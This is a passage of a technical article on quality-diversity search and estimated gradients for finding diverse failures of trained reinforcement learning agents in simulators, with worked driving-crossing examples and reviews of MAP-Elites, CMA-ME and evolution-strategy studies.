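# Estimated gradients for quality-diversity search in black-box simulators

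## Searching a simulator for many different failures

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a collection of solutions rather than just one. Each solution should score well on a chosen measure, and the solutions should differ from one another along dimensions that the user picks in advance. The methods grew out of evolutionary robotics, where researchers used them to build repertoires of walking gaits. Others have since applied them to video game levels, aerodynamic shapes and the testing of trained agents. In testing, a solution is a situation or an opponent, and it scores well if the agent under test does badly.

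The tests run in a simulator. At each *environment step*, the agent observes a *state* (such as the positions and speeds of nearby objects), chooses an *action*, and receives the next state and a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A full run is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the episode's rewards, often with later rewards weighted slightly less. The agent under test, the *victim*, has finished training, and its policy stays fixed. A tester can change the *scenario parameters*, a short list of numbers that set up the episode, such as starting positions and speeds. The tester can instead add an *adversary* to the victim's environment, an agent with its own policy that acts to make the victim fail. In that case, a solution is the full list of the adversary's network weights, which can contain many thousands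 of numbers.

### Why one worst case is not enough

An optimiser that searches only for the situation in which the victim's return is lowest will find one failure, perhaps with some near-copies of it. A diverse search can find several different failures, as in a case that Nikolaidis (2024) reviews in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*. A person labels packages while a robot stamps them, and the robot guesses which package the person is reaching for so that it can go to another. A diverse search over package positions and human behaviour found several causes of long delays. In one scenario, the simulated person moved too fast for the robot to guess the goal, and both went for the same package. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but the layout drove its arm towards its joint limits and it had to replan. In others, the two started on different packages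 and ended up needing the same one. A better goal predictor would help with the first problem but do little for the others.

A collection also shows where failures stop. In a second task from the same review, a person steers a robot arm by joystick while the robot infers the target. When the possible targets were more than a certain distance apart, the robot never ran out of time, however noisy the person's input. When they were closer together, the search found failures even for a nearly perfect operator. Uniform random sampling of the same scenarios covered only a small part of this collection. The search in these experiments also used a learned model of the simulator, so the comparison supports directed search in general rather than any single component of it.

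Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues took the same approach to simulated football in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). They tested TiZero, which its developers had described as mastering the eleven-a-side game. According to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), the search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and looked for the worst situation in each. It exposed a range of tactical errors, including offside.

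Testers have also changed how they count failures, so that repeats of one failure don't raise the total. *DreamTest* (2026), on testing reinforcement learning agents, counts the distinct failure behaviours each technique finds within a fixed simulator budget, because small perturbations can reproduce the same failure many times. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests robot policies that act on images and instructions. It groups test environments by how the policy internally represents them and sums the highest failure rate from each group, so variants in the same group add no more to the total than the worst of them.

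### Objective, measures and archive

The *objective* is the number that the search maximises, here usually a score for how badly the victim fails. A *measure* (some papers say "descriptor") is a number that describes how a solution behaves, which the tester uses to tell solutions apart. If a solution is a list $\theta$ of $n$ numbers, evaluating it once in the simulator gives an objective value $f(\theta)$ and $k$ measure values $m_1(\theta), \dots, m_k(\theta)$.

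The tester divides the range of each measure into intervals, forming a grid called the *archive*. Each cell keeps its *elite*, the best solution found so far among those whose measures fall inside the cell. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold a solution. The *QD score* is the sum of the elites' objective values, after shifting them so that none is negative.

A small invented example shows how the bookkeeping works. A driving policy approaches a crossing and a simulated pedestrian steps out. The scenario parameters set where the pedestrian starts, how fast he walks and when he moves. The objective is 10 minus the closest distance in metres between car and pedestrian, with a floor of 0, so a collision scores 10. The two measures are the car's speed when the pedestrian enters the road and the hardest braking during the episode. With three intervals for each, the archive has nine cells,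 and after a few episodes it might look like this:

| | Slow car | Medium speed | Fast car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak braking | 4 | empty | 7 |
| Moderate braking | empty | 6 | empty |
| Hard braking | 2 | empty | empty |

Four of nine cells hold an elite, so coverage is 44%, and the QD score is 4 + 7 + 6 + 2 = 19. Three new scenarios now arrive:

- The first produces a fast car that brakes hard and scores 3. Its cell is empty, so the archive takes it in. The QD score rises to 22 and coverage to 56%.
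- The second produces moderate braking at medium speed and scores 9. The elite in that cell has 6, so the newcomer replaces it. The QD score rises by the difference, to 25, and coverage stays at 56%.
- The third produces a fast car that brakes weakly and scores 5. The elite there has 7, so the archive rejects the newcomer and the QD score stays at 25.

The rejected scenario was worse for the victim than three of the five elites, but it lost because a solution competes only within its own cell. This rule keeps the collection varied.

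Coverage counts the cell with a score of 2 in full, although the car passed eight metres from the pedestrian and nothing went wrong. A tester therefore also has to count the cells that hold a real failure. Mouret and Clune (2015) point out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that a cell may be empty because no solution exists for it or because the search missed one.

The shift in the QD score matters whenever objectives can be negative, since filling an empty cell would otherwise lower the sum. Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the lowest objective value that entered any archive in the same environment:

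$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{\text{filled cells } i} \big( f(\theta_i) - f_{\min} \big)$$

Lowering $f_{\min}$ makes the QD score depend more on coverage and less on how severe the failures are. If $f_{\min}$ were −10 in the crossing example, the final score would be 75 instead of 25, and the extra 50 points would come only from five cells being full. QD scores computed with different minimums are therefore not comparable.

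### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune introduced the algorithm on which most later methods build, MAP-Elites. It starts by evaluating a batch of random solutions and placing them in the archive. Then it repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Select one of the elites at random.
2. Mutate a copy of it by changing its numbers slightly.
3. Evaluate the copy in the simulator, which gives its objective and its measures.
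4. Insert it if its cell is empty or if it beats the elite there. Otherwise discard it.

Nobody knows beforehand which parameters will produce, say, a fast car that brakes hard, so the algorithm cannot aim at that cell. It changes parameters and checks where the result lands. A mediocre elite is useful because its mutated copies may land in other cells and do well there. The literature calls such an elite a *stepping stone*. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which one shared search produced better solutions cell by cell than separate searches for each cell.

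The algorithm needs a large number of evaluations, each of which takes at least one episode. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, put the usual number for repertoires of robot behaviours at a few million. Much of the later research tries to reduce that number by proposing better candidates in steps 1 and 2. The *emitter* is the part of the algorithm that proposes new candidates. *Plain emitter search* uses random mutation or an adapted Gaussian, without a gradient.

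### Two plain emitters

Gaussian mutation adds independent random noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ to every parameter of an elite: $\theta' = \theta_i + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. Vassiliades and Mouret observed that elites from very different cells often resemble each other in their parameters, and they built this into a second operator, line mutation. It draws two elites, $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, and adds to the small independent noise a random step along the line between them:

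$$\theta' = \theta_i + \sigma_1\,\mathcal{N}(0, I) + \sigma_2\,(\theta_j - \theta_i)\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

The last factor is a single random number, so all parameters move together. The step also shrinks as the elites draw closer to each other. On a benchmark function with 100 parameters, line mutation found a better solution in 10,000 evaluations than Gaussian mutation did in 100,000. The gain was smaller on a simulated six-legged robot, where line mutation filled 7,274 of 10,000 cells after 500,000 evaluations, against about 6,700 for Gaussian mutation. The robot's elites seemed to fall into several separate clusters, which leaves fewer shared directions to exploit. Failures with unrelated causes may well form separate clusters too, though neither experiment searched for failures.

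*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) describes the other plain emitter, CMA-ME, which adapts its noise during the search. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over solutions, whose covariance matrix records which parameters should vary together. Each round it samples a batch from the Gaussian, evaluates every sample and ranks those that changed the archive. Samples that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by their objective. Samples that replaced an elite follow, ordered by how much they improved on it. The method then moves the Gaussian towards the top-ranked samples, or restarts from a randomly chosen elite if no sample changed the archive. Nikolaidis notes that this update approximates a gradient step on the QD score. CMA-ME still counts as a plain emitter here because every episode tests a candidate for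 the archive, and none is used only to estimate a gradient.

Fontaine and colleagues tested CMA-ME on the card game Hearthstone, searching for varied ways to beat a fixed set of opponents. This resembles an adversarial search, although the aim was strong play rather than diagnosis. Each solution was a network with 104 weights, and each run evaluated 50,000 networks over 200 games apiece. CMA-ME ended with a QD score of 63,396 and 29% of cells filled, compared with 30,122 and 21% for MAP-Elites with Gaussian mutation.

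CMA-ME has two limits that matter for testing. The first is that its covariance matrix has $n \times n$ entries, so the computation it needs rises steeply with the number of parameters. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) leaves CMA-ME out of an experiment with 9,216 parameters because the matrix would have had about 85 million entries. Nikolaidis reports that approximations of the matrix that need less computation often perform nearly as well. The second limit is that when the objective is flat, CMA-ME gets no signal about where to search once the nearby cells are full. This happens if every failure scores the same, as when a robot runs out of time. A successor, CMA-MAE, reduces this problem by gradually raising the score needed to enter a cell with each visit, so the search still favors rarely visited cells.

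### What a gradient offers and what it costs

A function's gradient is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. To compute the gradient of the objective, a program would have to trace the effect of a small change in $\theta$ through every environment step of the episode. It can do this through the victim's network but not through most simulators, because their code for resolving collisions, applying game rules and drawing random numbers returns the next state without derivatives. Such a simulator is a *black box* to the search, which supplies parameters and receives an objective and measures.

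Exact gradients help a great deal when they are available. In *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) compared methods on benchmark functions with 1,000 parameters and exact derivatives. On one benchmark, designed to make the edges of the archive hard to reach, their gradient-based method filled every cell in 10,000 iterations, while line mutation filled 14% and CMA-ME 1%. On another, where the task was to find joint angles that bring a simulated robot arm to each point within its reach, the gradient-based method filled 74%, line mutation 36% and CMA-ME 57%.

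Gradients should matter more for training adversaries than for choosing scenarios, because adversaries have many more parameters. For a small random change to $n$ parameters, the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. With ten scenario parameters that is roughly 0.3, so random mutation makes useful progress fairly often. With 20,000 adversary weights it is about 0.007, so almost none of the change is in a useful direction. However, a large random mutation can cross a region of poor solutions where a search that follows the local slope would get stuck.

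In a black-box simulator, a search has to estimate the gradient from data, either by perturbing the parameters many times or by reinforcement learning. Both methods use simulator runs. For illustration, if a search is limited to 10,000 episodes and each estimate takes 100, plain mutation can test 10,000 candidates, while a search that uses half its episodes for estimates gets 50 gradient directions and tests 5,000 candidates. It also matters whether the limit is counted in episodes or environment steps, because an episode may last ten steps or several thousand.

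A gradient guides the search, but estimating it uses episodes that could have tested new candidates, so a tester has to decide when the estimate is worth making. Most of the evidence on this tradeoff comes from teaching simulated robots to walk, where the objective is mainly forward speed and the measures record how long each foot touches the ground. Tjanaka and colleagues found that every method they tried there filled almost the whole archive, so the methods differed mainly in the quality of their elites. A tester may instead face a victim so competent that finding any failure at all is hard.

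## Setting up the search and running plain mutation first

Before choosing a search method, a tester must decide whether to search over scenario parameters or an adversary's network weights. This decision determines how many parameters there are to search and how much feedback each episode gives, and therefore which gradient estimates are possible.

### Scenario parameters or an adversary's policy

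Scenario parameters are fixed before the episode begins, and the search receives only the final result. If the car narrowly misses the pedestrian, the result does not show whether the pedestrian's speed or starting point mattered more.

An adversary acts at every environment step and the tester can reward it each time, so an episode of 200 steps yields 200 records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A reinforcement learning algorithm can use these records to identify which actions led to more reward. The adversary's network is differentiable even though the simulator is not, so the algorithm can also compute how to change each weight to make those actions more likely. The result is a *policy gradient*. Researchers have used one such algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train single adversaries that beat strong victims.

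The other way to estimate a gradient is to perturb the parameters at random, run an episode for each variant and compare the outcomes. This needs only a list of numbers to perturb and a score, so it works for both scenarios and adversaries. A policy gradient needs actions taken in states, which a scenario doesn't have. A tester can get around this by training a generator that samples a whole scenario as its single action, but the algorithm then has only whole outcomes to compare, so its estimate amounts to a perturbation estimate.

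The two kinds of solution also find different failures. An adversary can respond to its surroundings, for instance by stepping forward only when the car speeds up, which can cause failures that no fixed script would produce. It can also learn movements that no real pedestrian would make, and the tester then has to decide whether such a failure counts. A scenario is easier to keep within realistic limits, and a person can read its twelve numbers and see what happened.

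### The crossing in full

The example is again the driving policy and the pedestrian at the crossing, now with a complete set-up. An episode lasts 10 seconds, or 200 environment steps.

In the scenario version, the pedestrian follows a script. Seven numbers set his starting position (two of the seven), his direction, his walking speed, when he sets off, when he changes pace and his new pace. Three more set the car's initial speed, its distance from the crossing and its position within the lane. The last two set the grip of the road surface and the position of a parked van that blocks the view.

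In the adversary version, a network controls the pedestrian. At each step it takes in 32 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and car, and returns the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions. It has two hidden layers of 128 units, for a total of 4,224 + 16,512 + 258 = 20,994 weights.

| | Scenario version | Adversary version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to search | 12 | about 21,000 |
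| Feedback from one episode | one objective value | one objective value and 200 step rewards |
| Gradient by perturbation | possible | possible |
| Policy gradient | not available | possible |

Both versions use the same two measures, the car's speed at impact and the angle from which the pedestrian meets it. If the car and pedestrian never touch, both are measured at the moment of closest approach. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention for vehicle collisions. The archive divides each measure into 20 intervals, which gives 400 cells. Speeds range from 0 to 20 metres per second and angles cover the full circle, so each cell spans 1 metre per second by 18 degrees.

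The tester can't expect full coverage because some of these cells must stay empty. For example, a pedestrian cannot catch up with a car moving at 20 metres per second and touch its rear bumper.

### Objectives that reward near misses

The obvious objective, 1 if the car hits the pedestrian and 0 if it does not, fails when collisions are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that had learned to make a simulated humanoid stand. The typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. If a search runs 100 variants of a scenario on such an agent, the chance that even one ends in failure is below 0.1%. When none does, every variant scores 0 and the estimated gradient is zero.

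MAP-Elites can still add solutions under such an objective, because it accepts any solution that lands in an empty cell. But in a filled cell, a scenario where the car misses by ten centimetres cannot replace one where it misses by eight metres, because both score 0, so the search spreads across the archive without getting closer to a collision.

One remedy is to score how near the episode came to failing. Huang and colleagues search for dangerous behaviour by one vehicle near a self-driving car, and they use this objective:

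$$f(\theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the vehicle hits the tested car} \\ 0 & \text{if it hits another vehicle} \\ e^{-d_{\min}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance in metres. The second line stops the search from collecting crashes that don't involve the victim. Because of the exponential, the score changes most near a collision. A one-metre miss scores 0.37, a three-metre miss 0.05 and an eight-metre miss 0.0003. A method that only ranks solutions, such as CMA-ME, can still distinguish an eight-metre miss from a ten-metre miss. The difference barely affects an estimate that averages raw scores, so for such a method a linear score of 10 minus the distance is safer.

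Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the victim's accumulated reward instead. This requires no knowledge of what a near miss looks like, because the victim's designers have already written a reward function. But a slow or wasteful episode may score badly and still end safely, so Mazouni and colleagues also record a pass/fail verdict for each solution and use it after the search to pick out the real failures.

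Neither objective shows whether the victim could have done better. If the pedestrian runs into the side of a stationary car, the distance is zero and the driver did nothing wrong. *Regret* addresses this by measuring the gap between the victim's result and the best possible result in the same scenario. The best policy is usually unknown, so the football study *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* replaces it with a reference policy $\pi_R$:

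$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

$V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is the result for team A against team B from starting position $\theta$: 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does and 0 if neither scores. $\pi_T$ is the victim. Both terms use the victim as the opponent, so the difference shows how much better the reference did in the victim's place. With a noise-free estimate, a positive value proves that a better result was possible, but a value of zero doesn't rule one out, because the reference may be too weak to achieve it.

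In that study, the regret is averaged over four repeats, so it ranges from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. This scale is coarse but still distinguishes a position that the victim always handles worse from one that it sometimes handles worse. Each new position requires up to eight short games, four for each term.

An adversary also needs its objective divided into step rewards. For closest distance there is an exact way to do this. At each step, the tester pays the adversary the amount by which it has just beaten its own closest distance so far:

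$$r_t = \max\big(0,\ \min_{s<t} d_s - d_t\big)$$

The rewards add up to the initial distance minus the closest distance, so for a fixed starting point, maximising their sum is the same as minimising $d_{\min}$. The network also needs the closest distance so far as an input. Otherwise the same state could lead to different rewards, and a critic could not predict them. Regret is harder to split into per-step rewards because it compares two separate runs.

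### Predicting failures from a weaker victim

Uesato and colleagues kept the yes/no verdict but also used failures from the agent's training, because an agent fails far more often early in training, and often in ways related to its later failures. They trained a network on the record of that training to predict the probability of failure from the initial conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew a batch of ordinary initial conditions, ran only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

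They tested five agents in each of two simulators. In a driving game, the initial condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. For the median agent, random testing needed 1,000 episodes to find one failure, and the predictor needed 5. For the humanoid, random testing needed 110,000 episodes and the predictor needed 33. The median savings per agent were 198-fold and 3,100-fold, respectively. When measured in time, including the time to train the predictor, the savings were 27-fold and 61-fold. For the humanoid, this reduced the time from three days to little more than an hour.

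The same predictor can estimate how often the agent fails, which an archive cannot do. Uesato and colleagues sampled risky conditions more often, then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The method requires the training record, which an outside tester often will not have. It also requires the finished agent to fail in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If training removed every old weakness and left a new one, the predictor would have no examples of the new weakness to learn from. A simpler baseline in the same study shows the risk: it re-ran the initial conditions that had caused failures during training, and found no failures for one of the humanoids.

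Later work trains the predictor during the search rather than beforehand. Nikolaidis describes a loop in which a network predicts a scenario's objective and measures. A quality-diversity search first fills an archive using only these predictions, which take almost no compute. The simulator then evaluates a sample of that archive, and the network trains on the results before the next round. Early predictions are poor, but they lead the search to odd scenarios, which are useful training data. The loop improved the quality and diversity of the results in tests on game-playing agents. It suits scenario parameters well, since a network can learn to predict an outcome from a dozen numbers more easily than from 21,000 weights.

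*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, 2026) reports a smaller gain on four standard benchmarks. Its method, PRT, cut the amount of testing by more than half compared with random testing. It ranked among the best of several testers on both the amount of testing needed to find the first failure and the diversity of the tests. The possible saving depends heavily on how rare failures are, and is much larger for a victim that fails once in 110,000 episodes than for one that fails once in a hundred.

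### What plain search has found in adversarial tests

Three studies have run plain emitter search against fixed victims, and all three searched over scenarios. The searches ranged from two parameters and a few thousand short episodes to 42 parameters and more than a week of computing.

Mazouni and colleagues worked at a small scale, testing trained policies in three standard environments with 5,000 episodes per run and ten runs per method. In Lunar Lander, where the policy must land a spacecraft, a scenario is two numbers that set the initial push on the craft. In Bipedal Walker, it is a row of 15 obstacles of four types. In Taxi, it is the starting positions of a taxi and a passenger and the passenger's destination. They compared MAP-Elites with random testing, Novelty Search (which ignores the objective and looks only for new behaviour) and MDPFuzz, an earlier tool built to test policies.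 The table gives the number of distinct failing scenarios relative to random testing.

| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
| Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | about equal | 17% more | 27% fewer |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing on every task. Novelty Search did better on one task, but its results varied a lot between runs, so the objective seems to make the search more reliable. The comparison with MDPFuzz is weaker evidence because a separate replication, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024), found that the model MDPFuzz uses to steer its search towards new states did not help it find more faults, and a version without that model usually did better.

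The gains in diversity were less consistent. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, but there was no significant difference in the other two environments. The Lunar Lander measures were the position and vertical speed of the craft when it first touched the ground. But when Mazouni and colleagues compared the final states of the failed episodes instead, the failures from the quality-diversity searches were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They attribute this to the craft touching down in many different places and then sliding into the same edge of the landscape. The archive counted these failures as different although they ended in the same crash.

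The measures for the crossing should therefore describe the failure itself, such as impact speed and impact angle, rather than the car's speed when the pedestrian first appears. The choice of measures also affected how many faults the search found. Across four pairs of measures on Bipedal Walker, the advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing ranged from 11.5% to 30%.

In the 2026 journal version of the study, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues add episodes with random outcomes and a general-purpose set of measures that needs no knowledge of the task. They conclude that quality-diversity search improves the diversity of faults without significantly reducing their number. This claim is more cautious than the one in the conference version, which reported a significant increase in the number of faults.

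Huang and colleagues started from three recorded 15-second traffic situations: a turn across oncoming traffic, a fast lane change and a U-turn. The search altered the acceleration and steering of one nearby vehicle at every time step, within fixed limits. A solution is therefore two numbers per time step, far more in total than the twelve for the crossing. It is still a scenario, because all the changes are fixed before the episode begins and that vehicle cannot react. The measures were the average change in steering and the time and angle of impact, and the archive had 4,000 cells. The search used CMA-ME, modified to favor elites with empty cells around them when it restarted.

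The other methods received the same number of simulator runs. On the turn, CMA-ME with the new restart rule filled 56.5% of the archive, compared with 28% for the best competitor and 14% for random sampling. CMA-ME's QD score was 1,884, against 553 for the best competitor. In the other two situations, it scored 1,375 and 1,699, against 472 and 731.

Two of those competitors, REINFORCE and a variant that pushes its solutions apart, use policy gradients. None of the competitors kept an archive or used the measures during the search, and all of them were trying to maximise the objective. The result therefore shows the value of searching by cell, but it gives little evidence about whether a gradient would help a search that already does so. The study also has no run of MAP-Elites with simple mutation, and it compares CMA-ME with and without the new restart rule only on the lane change. There,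 the rule changed the QD score by between −11% and +33%, with the largest gain for the vehicle that was hardest to make dangerous.

The victim in these tests followed its recorded path, but braked and swerved if a vehicle came within five metres in front of it. A trained policy might leave fewer gaps. Near misses also add to the QD score, so the totals do not show how many cells held an actual collision.

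MADRID, the method in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, had the strongest victim of the three. Its solutions are the starting coordinates of 20 players and the ball, or 42 numbers, and each episode lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a normal game. It used 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier saved versions of the victim, TiZero, and three simple built-in bots, and kept a separate 160-cell grid for each. A run of 5,000 iterations with CMA-ME took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs, and the researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

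On random starting positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, since TiZero was better than every reference. On the positions the search found, the reference scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. Some failures were surprisingly basic. TiZero's players shot into their own goal under no pressure. They sprinted all the time and could not stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball. They shot from narrow angles when a teammate stood in a better place.

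A second baseline kept the archive but filled it with random positions instead of mutating earlier finds. It matched MADRID early in the run and then fell behind, which is direct evidence, on an adversarial task, that elites act as stepping stones. The measures were the ball's coordinates, which are part of the solution, so each new position's place in the archive was known in advance. In that respect the task was easier than the crossing, where the impact speed is unknown until the episode has run.

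### A first run on the crossing

These studies support starting with plain mutation for the scenario version of the crossing. A budget of 5,000 episodes, the same as in the fault-diversity study, is one million environment steps, or more than 12 episodes per cell with 400 cells. The first 1,000 episodes can be random scenarios and the rest line mutations of elites.

The random phase gives a rough failure rate and shows whether the objective varies at all. If nearly every scenario scores the same, the objective needs to be fixed before any gradient estimate can work. The mutation phase then shows how many cells hold a collision and whether that number is still rising when the budget runs out. Its result is also the baseline that any gradient method has to beat with the same number of episodes. Whether a gradient method can do so depends on how many episodes each estimate takes.

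### How far plain search reaches on policies

None of the three adversarial studies evolved the weights of an adversary. For policies, the evidence on plain search comes from simulated walking robots, and it may not apply to adversaries.

MAP-Elites did better than PPO in an early comparison. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on Locomotion Tasks* (Brych and Cully, 2020) trained a six-legged robot to walk as far as possible in five seconds. The simulator was deterministic, so one episode was enough to score a network exactly. In the first experiment, the network received only the time as input. After 255 million environment steps, the best MAP-Elites solution walked a median of 3 metres over 20 runs, compared with 1.5 metres for PPO. PPO often got stuck on solutions where the robot flipped onto its back and walked upside down.

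In the second experiment, the network received the positions of the robot's joints, as a real controller would. The gap almost closed. After 1.6 billion steps, or about 4.8 million episodes, the median was 6.9 metres for MAP-Elites and 6.6 metres for PPO. PPO improved much faster at the start, and across the settings that Brych and Cully tried, the median PPO run was still ahead after 75 million steps. MAP-Elites also returned between 3 and 25 different controllers that beat PPO's median, whereas PPO returned one policy per run.

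These networks had between 64 and 282 weights. The crossing adversary has about 75 times as many as the largest of them, which makes random mutation far less efficient. The study shows that plain search can match a policy gradient method on small networks if it has millions of episodes. A tester with a few thousand episodes would stop while PPO was ahead.

More recently, *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) added crossover to line mutation. Line mutation takes small steps, so a useful group of weights spreads through the archive only over many generations. The new method first perturbs both parents with line mutation, then cuts their lists of weights at the same random points. The new solution takes alternate stretches from each parent, so it can inherit a whole group of weights that work well together.

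The experiments used three simulated robots with 20 runs each. Compared with line mutation alone, crossover raised the QD score by 4.6% on one robot and 11.3% on another, and the difference on the third was not significant. Coverage rose only slightly, from 78.8% to 80.9% on the robot with the largest gain. Most of the improvement came from better solutions in cells that the search could already reach. On that robot, line mutation alone led early, and crossover overtook it later, when the archive held more good solutions to combine. A short run could therefore end before crossover takes the lead.

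Crossover can be added to a plain run without extra episodes, since it only changes how the search builds each candidate. It also has a natural meaning in the scenario version of the crossing, where a cut after the seventh number would combine the pedestrian from one scenario with the car, van and road from another. Hutchinson and colleagues did not use scenarios, and they tested crossover only against other mutation operators, so its gains cannot be compared with those of a gradient.

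## Estimating a gradient by perturbing parameters

The usual way to estimate a gradient by perturbation is an *evolution strategy*. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a simple form of it to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The quality-diversity methods described below use the same form.

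### The estimate

The method starts from a current solution $\phi$, for example a copy of an elite. It makes $N$ perturbed copies, runs an episode with each, and combines the scores:

$$\nabla f(\phi) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a list of $n$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each parameter. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation, and $f(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon_i)$ is the score of the $i$-th copy. Each term multiplies a score by the random direction that produced it, so directions with higher scores get more weight in the sum. Dividing by $N$ averages the terms, and dividing by $\sigma$ converts the average into a change in score per unit change in the parameters.

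If the pedestrian comes closer to the car when he walks faster, copies with positive noise on his walking speed score higher on average than copies with negative noise, so the entry for walking speed is positive. For a parameter with no effect, the positive and negative terms cancel on average. For small perturbations, the score is about $f(\phi) + \sigma\, g\cdot\varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The first part contributes nothing on average because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. The second contributes the average of $(g\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$, which equals $g$ because the entries of $\varepsilon$ are independent and have variance 1.

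When the perturbations are not small, the average of the estimate is the gradient of a blurred objective, the mean score over all Gaussian perturbations of $\phi$. Salimans and colleagues point out that the blur gives a usable slope even where the original objective has none. For example, suppose the objective is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the car hits the pedestrian only if he sets off later than 2 seconds into the episode. The objective is flat at a departure time of 1.5 seconds. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 seconds, about 16 in 100 perturbed episodes end in a collision, and the estimate correctly favors a later departure. With $\sigma$ = 0.1 seconds, a collision needs a perturbation of five standard deviations, so 100 episodes will almost certainly all score 0.

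### Mirrored pairs, ranks and the size of the perturbation

The term in $f(\phi)$ averages to zero, but it can still dominate the estimate when the sample is small. Suppose the objective is 10 minus the closest distance, the unperturbed score is 5, and $\sigma$ is 0.1 after rescaling the scenario parameters to comparable ranges. With 100 episodes, this term adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 to every entry of the estimate. If the true entries are 3 and −1, they are too small to distinguish from this error. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) derives the error and shows that it is proportional to the unperturbed score and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

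*Mirrored sampling* removes it at once. For every $\varepsilon$ the method also runs $-\varepsilon$ and uses only the difference between the two scores. With $m$ pairs, the estimate becomes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[f(\phi+\sigma\varepsilon_i)-f(\phi-\sigma\varepsilon_i)\big]\,\varepsilon_i$$

An invented example with two parameters and two pairs shows the arithmetic. The true gradient is (3, −1) and $\sigma$ is 0.1.

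| Episode | Noise on walking speed | Noise on departure time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, plus | 1.2 | −0.5 | 5.41 |
| Pair 1, minus | −1.2 | 0.5 | 4.59 |
| Pair 2, plus | −0.4 | 0.9 | 4.79 |
| Pair 2, minus | 0.4 | −0.9 | 5.21 |

The differences are 0.82 and −0.42. Multiplying each by its noise, adding the results and dividing by 2 × 2 × 0.1 gives (2.88, −1.97). Two pairs usually give a worse direction than this.

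Mirroring also cancels any change in score that is the same in both directions (Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues, 2018, *Guided evolutionary strategies*), so simple curvature does not distort the estimate. However, 100 episodes then explore only 50 directions. Subtracting the score of one unperturbed run instead would remove the same error and keep all 100 directions, but it would not remove the effect of curvature.

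*Rank normalisation* replaces each score with its position in the batch, scaled from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best. Salimans and colleagues found that this limits the influence of outliers and makes the search less likely to settle early in a poor local optimum. For the crossing, it would also fix the exponential near-miss score, where the raw difference between eight and ten metres is tiny. The tester has to give tied scores the same rank. Otherwise, a batch in which every episode scores 0 would still get a spread of ranks, and the search would take a sizeable step in a random direction.

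When episodes have random outcomes, a larger $\sigma$ makes the effect of a perturbation easier to distinguish from the randomness, but a smaller $\sigma$ keeps the blurred gradient closer to the true gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) analyzes an objective where the gap between the two gradients grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. On such an objective, a network with 20,994 weights would need a $\sigma$ about 42 times smaller than a 12-number scenario would to keep the same gap. Salimans and colleagues tried adapting $\sigma$ during training, saw no benefit and kept it fixed.

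### How accurate the estimate is

Accuracy depends mostly on how many pairs there are for each parameter. The simplest case to calculate is a linear objective without noise. The difference between the two scores in a pair is then exactly $2\sigma\, g\cdot\varepsilon_i$, so $\sigma$ drops out:

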